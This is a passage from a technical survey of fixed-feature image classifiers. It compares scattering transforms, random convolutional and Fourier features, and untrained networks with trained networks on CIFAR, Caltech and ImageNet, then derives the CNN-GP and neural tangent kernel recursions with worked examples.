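The second order makes the largest difference on both datasets. Filtering along the angle adds 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on Caltech-101. Oyallon and Mallat suggest that rotations matter more on Caltech-101 because its images are larger, so a rotation moves the pixels further.

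Feature selection uses the labels. For each class, the procedure fits a linear regression to a target that is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others. It picks the feature that best predicts the target, removes the part of each remaining feature that correlates with the chosen one, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 this leaves 2,000 features, or 200 per class. The gain from selection is larger on Caltech-101, probably because 30 training images per class are too few to fit a readout on all the features reliably.

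A Gaussian SVM, not a linear classifier, then classifies the images from the selected features, with the well-known accuracy of 82.3%. Strictly, this isn't the accuracy of fixed features, since the labels were used to choose and combine them. The accuracy without selection, 81.5%, is a better measure of fixed features. The Gaussian kernel doesn't change this, because it is also set in advance.

The best trained network in Oyallon and Mallat's comparison reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the trained network reached 65.4% and scattering 56.8%. This gap of just under 9 points is slightly smaller than the one on CIFAR-10, and Oyallon and Mallat point out that a network has only 500 images per class to learn from on CIFAR-100. Training methods have since improved, and even VGG-16 now reaches 72.7% on CIFAR-100, about 16 points above scattering.

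Scattering features reach 79.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, compared with 91.4% for trained networks. On Caltech-256, a harder dataset with 256 classes, the figures are 43.6% and 70.6%. The trained networks learned their features from ImageNet because the Caltech datasets are too small to train a deep network, so part of their lead comes from more than a million extra labelled photographs.

Oyallon and Mallat also compared scattering with methods that learned their features from the training images without labels. Those methods reached between 82.2% and 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so in 2014 scattering's fixed features did about as well as features learned without supervision. Features later built from image patches did considerably better than both.

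### Other wavelets

The result does not depend much on which wavelet is used, as long as it is complex-valued. Singh and Kingsbury replaced the Morlet wavelets with dual-tree wavelets in *Dual-Tree Wavelet Scattering Network with Parametric Log Transformation for Object Classification* (2017). Dual-tree wavelets are complex, have six fixed orientations, and need less computation because their filters are short. They enlarged each CIFAR image to 64 × 64 and to 48 × 48 pixels and transformed both versions, which gave 44,796 features. They then used the labels to select about 2,300 of these features and trained a Gaussian SVM, as Oyallon and Mallat had done.

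The dual-tree network got 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on CIFAR-100. The paper describes this as better than Oyallon and Mallat's earlier network on both datasets, but its table compares these results with 81.6% and 55.8%, and the 81.6% is for a version without filtering along the angle. Compared with the full version, the dual-tree network is 0.1 points better on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-100, or about ten of the 10,000 test images each time. It is somewhat faster, taking 0.78 seconds per image instead of 0.98.

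Singh and Kingsbury's features also depend slightly on the training data. They take the logarithm of each coefficient plus a constant, which they set for each scale so that the mean and median of the training coefficients are nearly equal. This step adds about one percentage point of accuracy.

Singh and Kingsbury repeated the experiment with smaller training sets. Below about 10,000 images, their classifier beat both trained networks they tried. With the smallest set, it was 39.3% accurate, compared with 34.9% for LeNet, an early convolutional network, and 10.1% for the deeper Network in Network. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 10%, so the deeper network had failed to train, and a better training recipe might have narrowed the gap. With all 50,000 images, Network in Network reached 89.6% and their classifier 82.4%.

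Simpler wavelets do worse. *Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (2015) reports 78.7% on CIFAR-10 for a version that only takes sums and absolute differences of neighbouring values. Dividing the angles more finely doesn't help either. In *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), fixed scattering features with a linear readout were less accurate on CIFAR-10 with 16 filters per scale than with 8, although learned filters improved with 16. The ceiling of slightly above 82% for SVM readouts therefore seems to come from the overall design, and better filters of the same type are unlikely to raise it by much.

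### Linear and nonlinear readouts

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) reports 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear readout on plain scattering features. A Gaussian SVM reached 80.3% with features up to order 2, but with order 1 alone it did about as well as the linear readout.

Some of the 8 points may come from differences in processing and training. Oyallon and Mallat took logarithms and converted the colours to brightness and colour bands. Zarka, Guth and Mallat compressed the features to 512 channels with a learned linear projection, normalised them at each position, and trained on randomly cropped and flipped images.

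The table lists the best results for scattering with each type of readout. The features differ slightly between columns, and on Caltech-101 both columns use versions that filter along the angle.

| Dataset | Linear readout | Nonlinear readout | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.57% (Gaussian SVM) | 99.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 82.4% (Gaussian SVM), 84.7% (fully connected layers) | 91.2% (ResNet-20) |
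| Caltech-101 | 68.8% | 79.9% (Gaussian SVM) | 91.4% (trained on ImageNet) |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 27.0% | 42.0% (two hidden layers) | 69.8% (ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 45.9% | 65.3% (two hidden layers) | 89.1% (ResNet-18) |

*Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) reports the 84.7%, which appears to be the highest published accuracy on CIFAR-10 for unmodified scattering features. The paper lists it among the unsupervised representations because the scattering part involves no training. But the fully connected layers of the readout learn features, which an SVM with a predefined kernel does not. The 84.7% is therefore weaker evidence about the fixed features than the lower 81.5% from an SVM without feature selection.

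A linear classifier on scattering features is still far more accurate than one on pixels, which gets only 39.5% on CIFAR-10. Zarka, Guth and Mallat also trained a network with a single hidden layer of learned filters, each covering an 8 × 8 patch. It reached 73.5%, about the same as the linear classifier on scattering features.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Zarka and colleagues used eight angles and windows 16 pixels wide (J = 4). Their transform produces 1,539 coefficients at each of the 14 × 14 positions, compared with 3 × 417 = 1,251 for the standard transform. The extra coefficients come from order 1, where they replaced the modulus with a rectifier and kept four phases of each wavelet. Each colour channel has 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 coefficients of order 1 instead of 32. Adding 384 of order 2 and one blurred copy of the image gives 513 per channel.

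A linear readout on these features had a top-1 accuracy of 26.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 44.7%. Zarka, Guth and Mallat later got 27.0% and 45.9% from the standard 1,251 channels, so the extra phases seem to make no difference. Their scattering classifier has 25.9 million parameters, all outside the wavelets. ResNet-18 reaches 69.8% top-1 with 11.7 million in total, so a lack of parameters does not explain the scattering classifier's low accuracy.

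Zarka and colleagues then replaced the linear readout with their network of two hidden layers, which raised top-1 accuracy to 42.0% and top-5 accuracy to 65.3%. Because the features were the same in both cases, the gain isolates the effect of the hidden layers. AlexNet has the same two hidden layers on top of learned convolutional layers and reaches 56.5% top-1, about 30 points above the linear readout. The hidden layers account for 16 of those points, and replacing the wavelets with learned convolutional layers accounts for the other 14 or so.

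Much of the 42.0% result therefore depends on features learned in the readout, which has 16.8 million weights between its two hidden layers alone. In a linear readout, each coefficient's effect on a class score is independent of the other coefficients. A hidden unit can respond to a combination, such as a certain texture together with a certain colour, and the transform leaves most such combinations to the readout. The transform does not mix information across colours or scales, which Oyallon and Mallat name as a likely place for improvement.

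At J = 4, the value used on ImageNet, scattering features still contain most of what a person could see in the picture, but in a form from which a linear readout cannot separate a thousand classes. Oyallon and colleagues tested how much the features retain by starting from random noise and adjusting it until its scattering coefficients matched those of a 256 × 256 photograph. This recovered the photograph well for J up to 4, but corners and borders began to go missing from J = 5 on.

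Even 65.3% top-5 accuracy was not a strong result for features learned without labels or gradient training. Zarka and colleagues note that in 2011, before AlexNet, SIFT descriptors with an encoding fitted to the training images reached 74.3%, although that figure comes from averaging several models.

### Why accuracy falls from CIFAR to ImageNet

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and trained networks are less accurate on it too, so some of the drop in accuracy is not due to scattering. The gap between scattering and a trained network is a better measure of the part that is. With the linear readout of Zarka, Guth and Mallat, this gap is 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 43 points on ImageNet.

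Zarka and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on photographs of objects to how images vary within a class. Digits and textures vary mostly by shifts and small deformations, which the scattering transform turns into changes that a linear readout can disregard. Photographs of objects have two further sources of variation. One is clutter. A photograph of a teapot may also show a table, cups and a window, which all add to the scattering coefficients. The other is the structure of the objects themselves. Teapots can be round or square, plain or flowered, and no shift, rotation or small deformation turns one into another. Making the transform invariant to a larger group of geometric transformations would not help, because these differences are not geometric. Zarka and colleagues conclude that removing the clutter while keeping the classes apart requires some form of supervised learning.

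Zarka, Guth and Mallat's measurements of the Fisher ratio support the first half of this account. The ratio compares the distances between class averages with the spread of images within each class, and a higher ratio means the classes are easier to separate with a linear readout. Replacing pixels with scattering features raises it from 19 to 130 on MNIST, but only from 6.7 to 12 on CIFAR-10. The transform removes most of the spread within a class of digits, but much less within a class of photographs.

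*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2014) compared scattering on Caltech with the successive layers of a network trained on ImageNet, using a linear SVM as the readout each time, and showed where trained features outperform scattering.

| Features | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, 1 layer | 51.2% | 19.3% |
| Trained network, 1 layer | 44.8% | 24.6% |
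| Scattering, 2 layers | 68.8% | 34.6% |
| Trained network, 2 layers | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| Trained network, 3 layers | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| Trained network, 7 layers | 85.5% | 72.6% |

Two layers of wavelets are about as accurate as two trained layers. They do somewhat better on Caltech-101 and somewhat worse on Caltech-256, where the scattering features were computed from grey images. Adding more layers keeps improving the trained network, but adding a third layer of wavelets did not reduce the errors. This fits the idea that the first layers deal mainly with geometry and later layers with something wavelets do not capture.

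Cotter and Kingsbury (2017), in *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks*, offer a more specific explanation. They found the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated each scattering channel and projected the responses back into pixels. First-order channels responded to edges, much like the first layer of AlexNet. Many second-order channels responded to checkerboards and rippled edges, whereas the second stage of a trained VGG network also responded to corners, crosses and curves. They suspect that checkerboards help distinguish textures more than objects, and that this causes the gap on CIFAR-10. They inferred this from the patterns and did not test it with a classifier.

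The clutter explanation is more convincing, but the evidence for it is also indirect. Zarka and colleagues found that using a learned dictionary to discard about half the energy of the scattering features makes a linear readout far more accurate, as one would expect if much of that energy were clutter. A direct test would compare accuracy on the same objects with and without their backgrounds.

Some of the fall in accuracy may also come from ordinary shifts in an object's position that are too large for the transform's usual windows. A window covers a quarter of the image's width on CIFAR-10 but only a fourteenth on ImageNet. An object that moves across an ImageNet photograph therefore soon leaves its window, and the readout has to handle the change. Wider windows would lose detail, as the reconstructions show.

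### Results from 2025 and 2026

No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on these accuracies with unmodified scattering features on CIFAR or ImageNet. Researchers still use the transform for other purposes. Fichera and colleagues combine it with a Gaussian process, a kernel method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and test the combination on regression tasks such as mapping wealth from images of countries absent from the training data. They offer it as a simple baseline and say they are not aiming for the highest accuracy. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses standard second-order features from Kymatio to study how AI-generated images differ from human-made ones.

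New versions of the scattering transform have mostly been tested on easy datasets. *Scattering Networks on Noncommutative Finite Groups* (2025) builds one from a different family of symmetries and reports a best accuracy of 97.08% on MNIST with an SVM. Bruna and Mallat reached 99.57% in 2012, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 paper used only 2,400 test images, while the earlier result was on the full test set.

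## How far do randomly drawn filters get?

The filters in a scattering transform are designed. A simpler option is to draw the filters at random and never train them. With a linear readout, the best random features reach 73% to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching or somewhat exceeding scattering features with the same readout. On ImageNet they reach 10% to 18% top-1 accuracy, compared with 27% for scattering.

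### Random cosines

Random features are best known as a way to speed up kernel methods, whose similarity table K is too large to store for big datasets. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht proposed replacing the kernel with random features whose inner product is close to k(x, y), and fitting a linear readout on those features.

Their method applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, which are called shift-invariant. ("Shift" here means adding the same numbers to both inputs, not moving the picture sideways.) The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), is one example. By a theorem of Bochner, every continuous kernel of this type that equals 1 at x = y is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution p(ω) over frequencies. For real-valued kernels this means

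k(x, y) = E[cos(ω · (x − y))],

where E is the average over frequencies ω drawn from p. For the Gaussian kernel above, every entry of ω is an independent standard normal number.

The identity cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b then separates x from y. Draw D frequencies and define the features

z(x) = (1/√D) (cos ω₁·x, …, cos ω_D·x, sin ω₁·x, …, sin ω_D·x).

The inner product z(x) · z(y) is the sample average of the D values cos(ω_j · (x − y)), and its expected value is the kernel. Its typical error therefore shrinks like 1/√D, so halving the error takes four times as many features.

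Take two inputs at distance 1, for which the Gaussian kernel is e^(−1/2) = 0.607. Suppose four draws of ω · (x − y) give 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. Their cosines are 0.955, 0.362, 0.697 and 0.878, and the mean, 0.723, differs from the kernel by 0.12. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) derives the exact variance, which for the Gaussian kernel gives a typical error of (1 − k²)/√(2D), where k is the kernel value and D is the number of draws.

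| Frequencies D | Features | Typical error at k = 0.607 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0045 |

A common variant replaces the sines and cosines with √2 cos(ω·x + b), where b is a random offset. Sutherland and Schneider proved that this variant is always noisier than the sine-and-cosine version for the Gaussian kernel, but all three software libraries they checked used it. With 200 features, its typical error in this example is 0.059, compared with 0.045 for the other version.

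The error for a single pair of inputs does not depend on how many numbers describe each input. Rahimi and Recht show that with D random frequencies, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2), so about 1,060 frequencies keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability. A guarantee for all possible pairs at once requires many more frequencies, because the required D grows with how many numbers describe each input. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 numbers, and an error of 0.1, even Sutherland and Schneider's tighter bound requires more than five million features.

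In practice, far fewer features can be enough. On a census dataset with 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht got an error rate of 14.9% in 9 seconds with D = 500, while an exact SVM took 7 minutes to get 15.1%. On a forest-cover dataset, however, random cosines had an error rate of 11.6% with D = 5,000, compared with 2.2% for the exact SVM. Rahimi and Recht argue that this is because cosines suit tasks that need smooth interpolation, and this one depends more on remembering individual examples.

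Neither dataset contains images. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels ignores how the pixels are arranged, which is a weakness for images. Scrambling the pixels of every CIFAR image in the same way would leave the distances between images unchanged, and therefore the classifier's accuracy too.

### Random convolutional filters

The recipe also works with functions other than the cosine. For any function h_w(x) with random weights w, the average of h_w(x)h_w(y) over the draws is a kernel, and a finite number of draws approximates it. A convolutional version draws a small filter w, for example 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, or 75 random numbers. It convolves the image with w, applies the rectifier (also called the ReLU), and pools the results by adding them up over a window. Write p_i(x) for the patch of image x at position i. The feature is then

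f_w(x) = Σᵢ max(0, w · p_i(x)),

and multiplying out the sums gives the kernel

E[f_w(x) f_w(y)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(p_i(x), p_j(y)), with κ(p, q) = E[max(0, w·p) max(0, w·q)].

This kernel compares every patch in a window of one image with every patch in the same window of the other. It therefore still matches a cat's ear that has moved by two pixels, unless the ear has left the window. More layers of random filters can follow, and the kernel has an exact formula when each layer has infinitely many filters.

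Randomly drawn weights contain no information about images, so any advantage over raw pixels must come from the architecture. Each filter is local, combining only neighbouring pixels, which are the most likely to belong to the same edge or texture. Its weights are shared across positions, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears, and pooling then discards the exact position. The nonlinear step is also essential, because without it every feature would be a weighted sum of pixels, which a linear readout can already compute from the raw image.

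Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, measured how much the architecture contributes. They converted CIFAR-10 to grey images, applied one layer of random filters, squared the responses instead of rectifying them, and summed over small regions. With a linear SVM as the classifier, the best of 11 designs reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 28.2% on raw pixels. Training the filters raised the best accuracy to 59.5%, so the architecture alone accounts for 25 of the 31 points between pixels and trained filters. This probably understates the value of training, because the networks had a single layer of filters and the final training with labels stopped after 80 steps. Still, many designs with trained filters were less accurate than a better design with random filters.

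To test how much weight sharing matters, Saxe and colleagues drew a different random filter for each position. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5 points on the grey CIFAR-10 images and 3.8 points on NORB, a dataset of photographed toys. Even without sharing, the features were clearly better than raw pixels, so locality, squaring and pooling seem to matter more than weight sharing.

They also proved which input excites such a unit most. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the sum of squared responses is proportional to the sum, over all frequencies, of the filter's squared strength times the image's squared strength. For an image of fixed norm, this sum is largest when all the image's energy is at the filter's strongest frequency, so the best input is a plain stripe pattern. Shifting the stripes makes no difference. For ordinary filters, which do not wrap around, a stripe pattern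 is still nearly the best input if the region is large.

Each unit thus measures roughly what a first-order scattering coefficient measures. But a random filter is much less selective than a wavelet. The theorem only identifies the input that produces the strongest response, and a random filter may respond almost as strongly to quite different stripes.

Some design choices matter even when all the weights are random. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) use the output of a random single-output network as one feature, and redraw the weights for each new feature. In all three architectures where they varied the nonlinearity, the sigmoid (an S-shaped function) gave the worst features. Removing ResNet-18's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, also made its features worse.

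### Deep random features on CIFAR-10

Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017), in *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, found a way to draw features for a kernel with several layers without running a random network. They describe the kernel by a graph with the same layout as a convolutional network. The similarity of two images at a node is σ̂(ρ), where ρ is the average similarity at the nodes below it and

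σ̂(ρ) = a₀ + a₁ρ + a₂ρ² + ….

The form of σ̂ depends on the nonlinearity, such as the ReLU. The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Drawing one feature then takes three steps:

1. Start at the top node and draw a power l with probability a_l.
2. Choose l of the nodes below at random, allowing repeats, and draw a feature for each in the same way.
3. Multiply the l features together. At the bottom of the graph, a feature is a simple function of one input value.

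This sampling gives the right kernel on average because choosing a node at random averages the kernels of the nodes below, and multiplying independent features multiplies their kernels. The features also take little computation. With the ReLU, each uses about one input value on average, however deep the graph is, whereas a random cosine uses every pixel. In a convolutional graph, values multiplied together tend to be neighbours. Daniely and colleagues confirmed this by drawing 500,000 features for each of four kernels. In the kernel without convolutions, all pairs of pixels were equally likely to appear together.

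For CIFAR-10, they used two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and drew a million features. They trained the linear readout on random 24 × 24 crops with random flips and changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. They also trained ordinary networks with the same layouts.

| Architecture | Random features | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 filters, then 5 × 5 (best) | 72.9% | 77.1% |
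| 5 × 5 filters, then 5 × 5 (worst convolutional) | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| Fully connected | 60.0% | 55.1% |

Across the nine convolutional layouts, the trained networks were 3 to 5 points more accurate. These networks were small, however, and AlexNet reaches 89.1% on the same dataset, so the full loss in accuracy from not training the filters is much larger. The fully connected kernel, which treats all pixels alike, is about 13 points less accurate than the best convolutional one. It is also shallower, but depth is probably not the reason, since Amid and colleagues found that adding layers to a fully connected random network did not improve its features.

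The features behind the 72.9% depend partly on data, because Daniely and colleagues reduced each patch to its 10 to 16 principal components before the first layer. These are the directions in which image patches vary most, and finding them requires images. Scattering with a linear readout reaches about the same accuracy, 72.3%, with far fewer features. A single layer of random filters can do better, and Thiry and colleagues reached 78.6% with one when they replaced patches sampled from training images with random noise.

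### Untrained networks on ImageNet

The ImageNet results are much lower. All the figures here are for a linear readout.

| Features | Number of features | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | about 150,000 | 3.4% |
| Random ResNet-18 networks | 4,096 | 10.3% |
| Random ResNet-18 networks | 31,568 | 12.2% |
| Untrained VGG-style network | 8,192 | 12.9% |
| Untrained AlexNet | under 10,000 | 18.3% |

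The pixel and ResNet-18 results are from Amid and colleagues. Their random features are three times as accurate as pixels and use 1/37 as many numbers per image. But each feature is the output of a separate network, so computing 31,568 features requires running every image through 31,568 networks. A two-layer readout, which can learn its own mixtures of the random features, reached 15.2%.

The last two rows are baselines from *Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017) for a network trained on video and sound. The AlexNet result came from experiments for *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), which froze the network, pooled a layer's outputs to fewer than 10,000 numbers and fitted a linear readout. Thiry and colleagues cite *Look, Listen and Learn* for an accuracy of 18.9%, but that paper reports 18.3%.

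Untrained AlexNet probably does better than the random ResNets partly because its features keep some information about position, while each ResNet reduces the whole image to one number. The AlexNet figure is also the best over several settings, including the choice of layer. In the same comparison, trained AlexNet reached 51.0% and the trained VGG-style network 59.2%, which are 33 and 46 points higher than with random weights. On CIFAR-10, Daniely and colleagues found a difference of at most about 5 points, though their trained networks were much weaker.

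Arandjelović and Zisserman also looked for individual units that respond to a recognisable category. They used videos of 34 kinds of action, such as playing the accordion, and counted a category as covered if at least four of the five frames that activated some unit most strongly belonged to it. The trained network's 512 units covered 10 categories, and the untrained network's covered one. Random features can still help a classifier, but the readout has to identify each class by combining many units that mean little on their own.

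### Why more features help less and less

In the experiment by Amid and colleagues, using nearly eight times as many features raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.9 points. Each new feature comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it only refines the estimate of the same kernel, and precision grows slowly, as √D for D features. With infinitely many features, the readout would be equivalent to one that uses the exact kernel. If that kernel assigns a higher similarity to a teapot and a helmet than to two teapots, drawing more features will not correct it, whereas training can change the filters themselves.

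Daniely and colleagues give a bound that shows when extra features stop being useful. For features of bounded size, the expected loss exceeds the best achievable with the kernel by at most a constant times

√8/√m + 1/√q,

where m is the number of training images and q the number of features. With 50,000 images and a million features, the second term is only 8% as large as the first, so further features can hardly improve the bound.

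Experiments on speech are consistent with this. Tu, Roelofs and colleagues (2016), in *Large Scale Kernel Learning using Block Coordinate Descent*, classified speech sounds with 2.25 million training examples. The full table K for these examples takes up 40 terabytes. With 100,000 or more random cosines, the error rate came within 1% of the full kernel's 33.5%.

The ImageNet experiment had probably not reached this stage. For 1.28 million images and 31,568 features, the second term of the bound is still about twice the first. If the shortfall in accuracy also shrinks like 1/√q, extrapolating from the two ResNet-18 results gives a limit of about 13%, half the accuracy of scattering. Two measurements are a weak basis for extrapolation, but the trend would have to be very different for the limit to match scattering.

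On CIFAR, Amid and colleagues got their best features from a small random network with two convolutional layers, and the features from random ResNets got worse as the networks grew.

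## How is the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network computed?

Drawing more random filters only gives a better estimate of the same kernel, so it makes sense to compute the kernel directly. For a convolutional network with infinitely many channels (filters) in every layer, a short recursion gives the exact similarity of two images without building the network. One version gives the CNN-GP kernel, which describes a network in which only the last layer is trained. The other has an extra term and gives the convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK), which describes a network in which gradient descent trains every layer.

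### Why the similarity stops being random

Suppose an untrained network has m channels in some layer. The similarity of two images x and x′ at that layer is the average product of their responses:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_c y_c(x) y_c(x′).

The weights are random, so K is random. In the first layer each channel has its own independent filter, so the typical error of K shrinks like 1/√m, as with random cosines. For two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, and one layer of ReLU units with the usual scaling, the expected similarity is 0.609. The typical error is about 0.16 with 100 channels and 0.016 with 10,000.

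Deeper layers are harder to analyze because all the channels of layer 2 take the same random layer 1 as input and so are not independent. In *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) handle this by holding layer 1 fixed. Each channel of layer 2 sums the outputs of layer 1 with fresh Gaussian weights, so these sums are jointly Gaussian for the two images, and their covariance depends on layer 1 only through the similarities K. If those similarities have converged to fixed numbers, the channels of layer 2 are independent draws from a known distribution, and their average converges too. The same argument then applies to each later layer. Novak and colleagues prove the result for all layers growing at the same time, provided that the derivative of the nonlinearity grows no faster than exponentially, which holds for the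 ReLU.

The class scores of the infinitely wide untrained network are still random. For any set of images, they are jointly Gaussian with covariance K, so they form a Gaussian process (the "GP" in CNN-GP). Training only the last layer fits a linear readout on infinitely many random features, which is kernel regression with K.

### Why training hardly changes the kernel

If gradient descent adjusts all the layers, the features change during training, and it isn't obvious that any fixed kernel describes the result. But there is a kernel hidden in gradient descent itself. Write u_i for the network's output on training image i, y_i for its label as a number, and ∇f(x) for the gradient, which lists how much the output on x changes per unit change in each weight. With the squared error and infinitely small steps, the weights θ move according to

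dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ).

The output on image i changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement, so

duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ), where Hᵢⱼ = ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩.

H is a table of similarities between pairs of images. Two images count as similar if a change to the weights that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. The equation holds at any width, but in an ordinary network H changes along with the weights.

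In a very wide network, H barely changes during training. Under the standard scaling, each of m weights affects the output with strength about 1/√m. Training can therefore change the output by roughly 1 by moving each weight only 1/√m in the helpful direction, since m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. Each weight has to move less in a wider network, so the gradients stay close to their initial values. The initial H also approaches a fixed table H* as the width grows, for the same reason that K did.

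With H = H* throughout, the error on the training images decays as u(t) − y = e^(−H*t) (u(0) − y). This is gradient descent on a kernel regression problem, which is convex, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out, although training an ordinary network is not. If the outputs start at zero, the finished network predicts

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where H*α = y.

The kernel k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), named after the paper *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). An image's feature vector is the gradient ∇f(x) at the random initial weights, so the infinitely wide network is a fixed-feature classifier even though every layer trains.

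Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved a version for finite networks. On any given test input of length 1, the outputs of the trained network and of kernel regression differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, uses the ReLU, and has the same width m in every hidden layer.
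- All weights start as independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the standard factor √(2/m) scales each hidden layer.
- Training minimises the squared error with infinitely small steps and runs to the end.
- A small constant κ multiplies the output, so that the untrained network outputs almost zero. Otherwise its random initial output would remain in the prediction.
- The smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of H* is positive, and m exceeds some polynomial in the number of layers, the number of training examples, 1/λ₀, 1/κ and log(1/δ).

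The earlier proof in *Neural Tangent Kernel* let the widths go to infinity one layer after another and covered only a limited training time. The newer theorem removes both restrictions, but it does not give the degree of the polynomial, so it can't be used to check whether a particular network is wide enough. Arora and colleagues give an explicit bound for the kernel at the start of training. For a network with L hidden layers, a width of order L⁶ log(L/δ)/ε⁴ brings the kernel within (L + 1)ε of its limit. By this bound, halving the error requires 16 times the width.

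None of this strictly covers convolutional networks. Arora and colleagues derive the CNTK by the same reasoning, but one step treats two sets of quantities as independent, which they justify only for fully connected networks. They credit Greg Yang with making that step rigorous for convolutional networks in the infinite limit.

The kernel can also stay constant during training when the network's depth, rather than its width, goes to infinity. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Depth-induced NTK*, under certain conditions, for a network whose output combines regularly spaced layers.

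### The recursion for the CNN-GP kernel

The recursion compares every position i in one image, x, with every position i′ in the other, x′. For two 32 × 32 images, this takes a table of 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million. Up to constant factors, the steps for a network with 3 × 3 filters are as follows.

1. **Pixels.** K(i, i′) is the inner product of the two pixels' colour values.
2. **Patches.** S(i, i′) = (1/9) Σ_δ K(i + δ, i′ + δ), where δ runs over the nine offsets in a 3 × 3 patch. Positions outside the image count as zero.
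3. **ReLU.** Let a² be the entry of S that compares position i of x with itself, and a′² the corresponding entry for position i′ of x′. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is S(i, i′)/(aa′). The new table is K(i, i′) = aa′ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.
4. **Further layers.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 once for each further layer.
5. **Output.** If the last layer has a separate weight for each position, average the entries K(i, i) on the main diagonal. If the network averages over positions first (global average pooling), average all the entries.

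Step 2 uses the same offset in both images because each filter weight multiplies the pixel at its own offset, and products of two different weights average to zero.

Step 3 is the exact average of 2 max(0, u) max(0, v) over jointly Gaussian u and v with the covariances in S. The factor 2 makes up for the half of the responses that the ReLU sets to zero. For inputs of length 1, the result is the closed form of the function σ̂ that Daniely and colleagues expanded as a power series to draw their random features. Arora and colleagues applied the formula to all the entries at once on a GPU, which let them compute pooled kernels exactly. Novak and colleagues had estimated these kernels by averaging over random finite networks.

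No training image appears anywhere in the recursion, so the kernel is data-independent unless the images go through whitening or a similar step first.

Novak and colleagues found, surprisingly, that without pooling, a convolutional network has exactly the same kernel as a network with a separate random filter at every position. The recursion shows why. Without pooling, the output uses only the main diagonal, where i = i′. Step 2 computes each entry from entries with the same displacement between i and i′, and step 3 works on one entry at a time, so comparisons between different positions never reach the output. Weight sharing affects only those comparisons, so it changes the kernel only when there is pooling.

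### One ReLU step by hand

Take two vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is cos 60° = 0.5, and θ = π/3 = 1.047. The ReLU step gives

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π = (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/3.142 = 1.913/3.142 = 0.609.

A vector compared with itself has θ = 0, and the formula gives (0 + π)/π = 1, so the lengths are unchanged. The similarity of the two different vectors rises from 0.5 to 0.609, which means the ReLU reduces the angle between them from 60 to about 52 degrees.

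### The tangent term

The CNN-GP kernel counts only what the last layer can learn. The CNTK adds a contribution from the weights of every earlier layer, which requires a second table T. In the first layer T equals S, because the gradient with respect to a first-layer filter is built from the image patches themselves. After each ReLU step, the recursion computes

Θ(i, i′) = K(i, i′) + (1 − θ/π) T(i, i′),

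and the patch averages of Θ become the T of the next layer. The output step then averages the entries of Θ instead of K.

The first term, K, comes from training the weights applied to this layer's features. The second comes from training the filters below. A change in one of those filters reaches the output only through ReLU units that are on, so it contributes to the kernel between two images only through units that are on for both. A random unit is on for both images with probability (π − θ)/(2π), and the factor 1 − θ/π is twice that probability.

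For the vectors in the example, the factor is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so one step gives

0.609 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.609 + 0.333 = 0.942.

For a vector compared with itself, the result is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Dividing by this diagonal value puts the two kernels on the same scale and gives 0.942/2 = 0.471. With the tangent term, the similarity between the two vectors is lower than under the CNN-GP kernel, and slightly lower than it was at the start.

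Repeating the step, without any patches, gives the kernels of deeper fully connected networks for the same two vectors:

| ReLU layers | GP kernel | Tangent kernel | Tangent kernel, self-similarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 2 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 1.352 | 3 | 0.451 |
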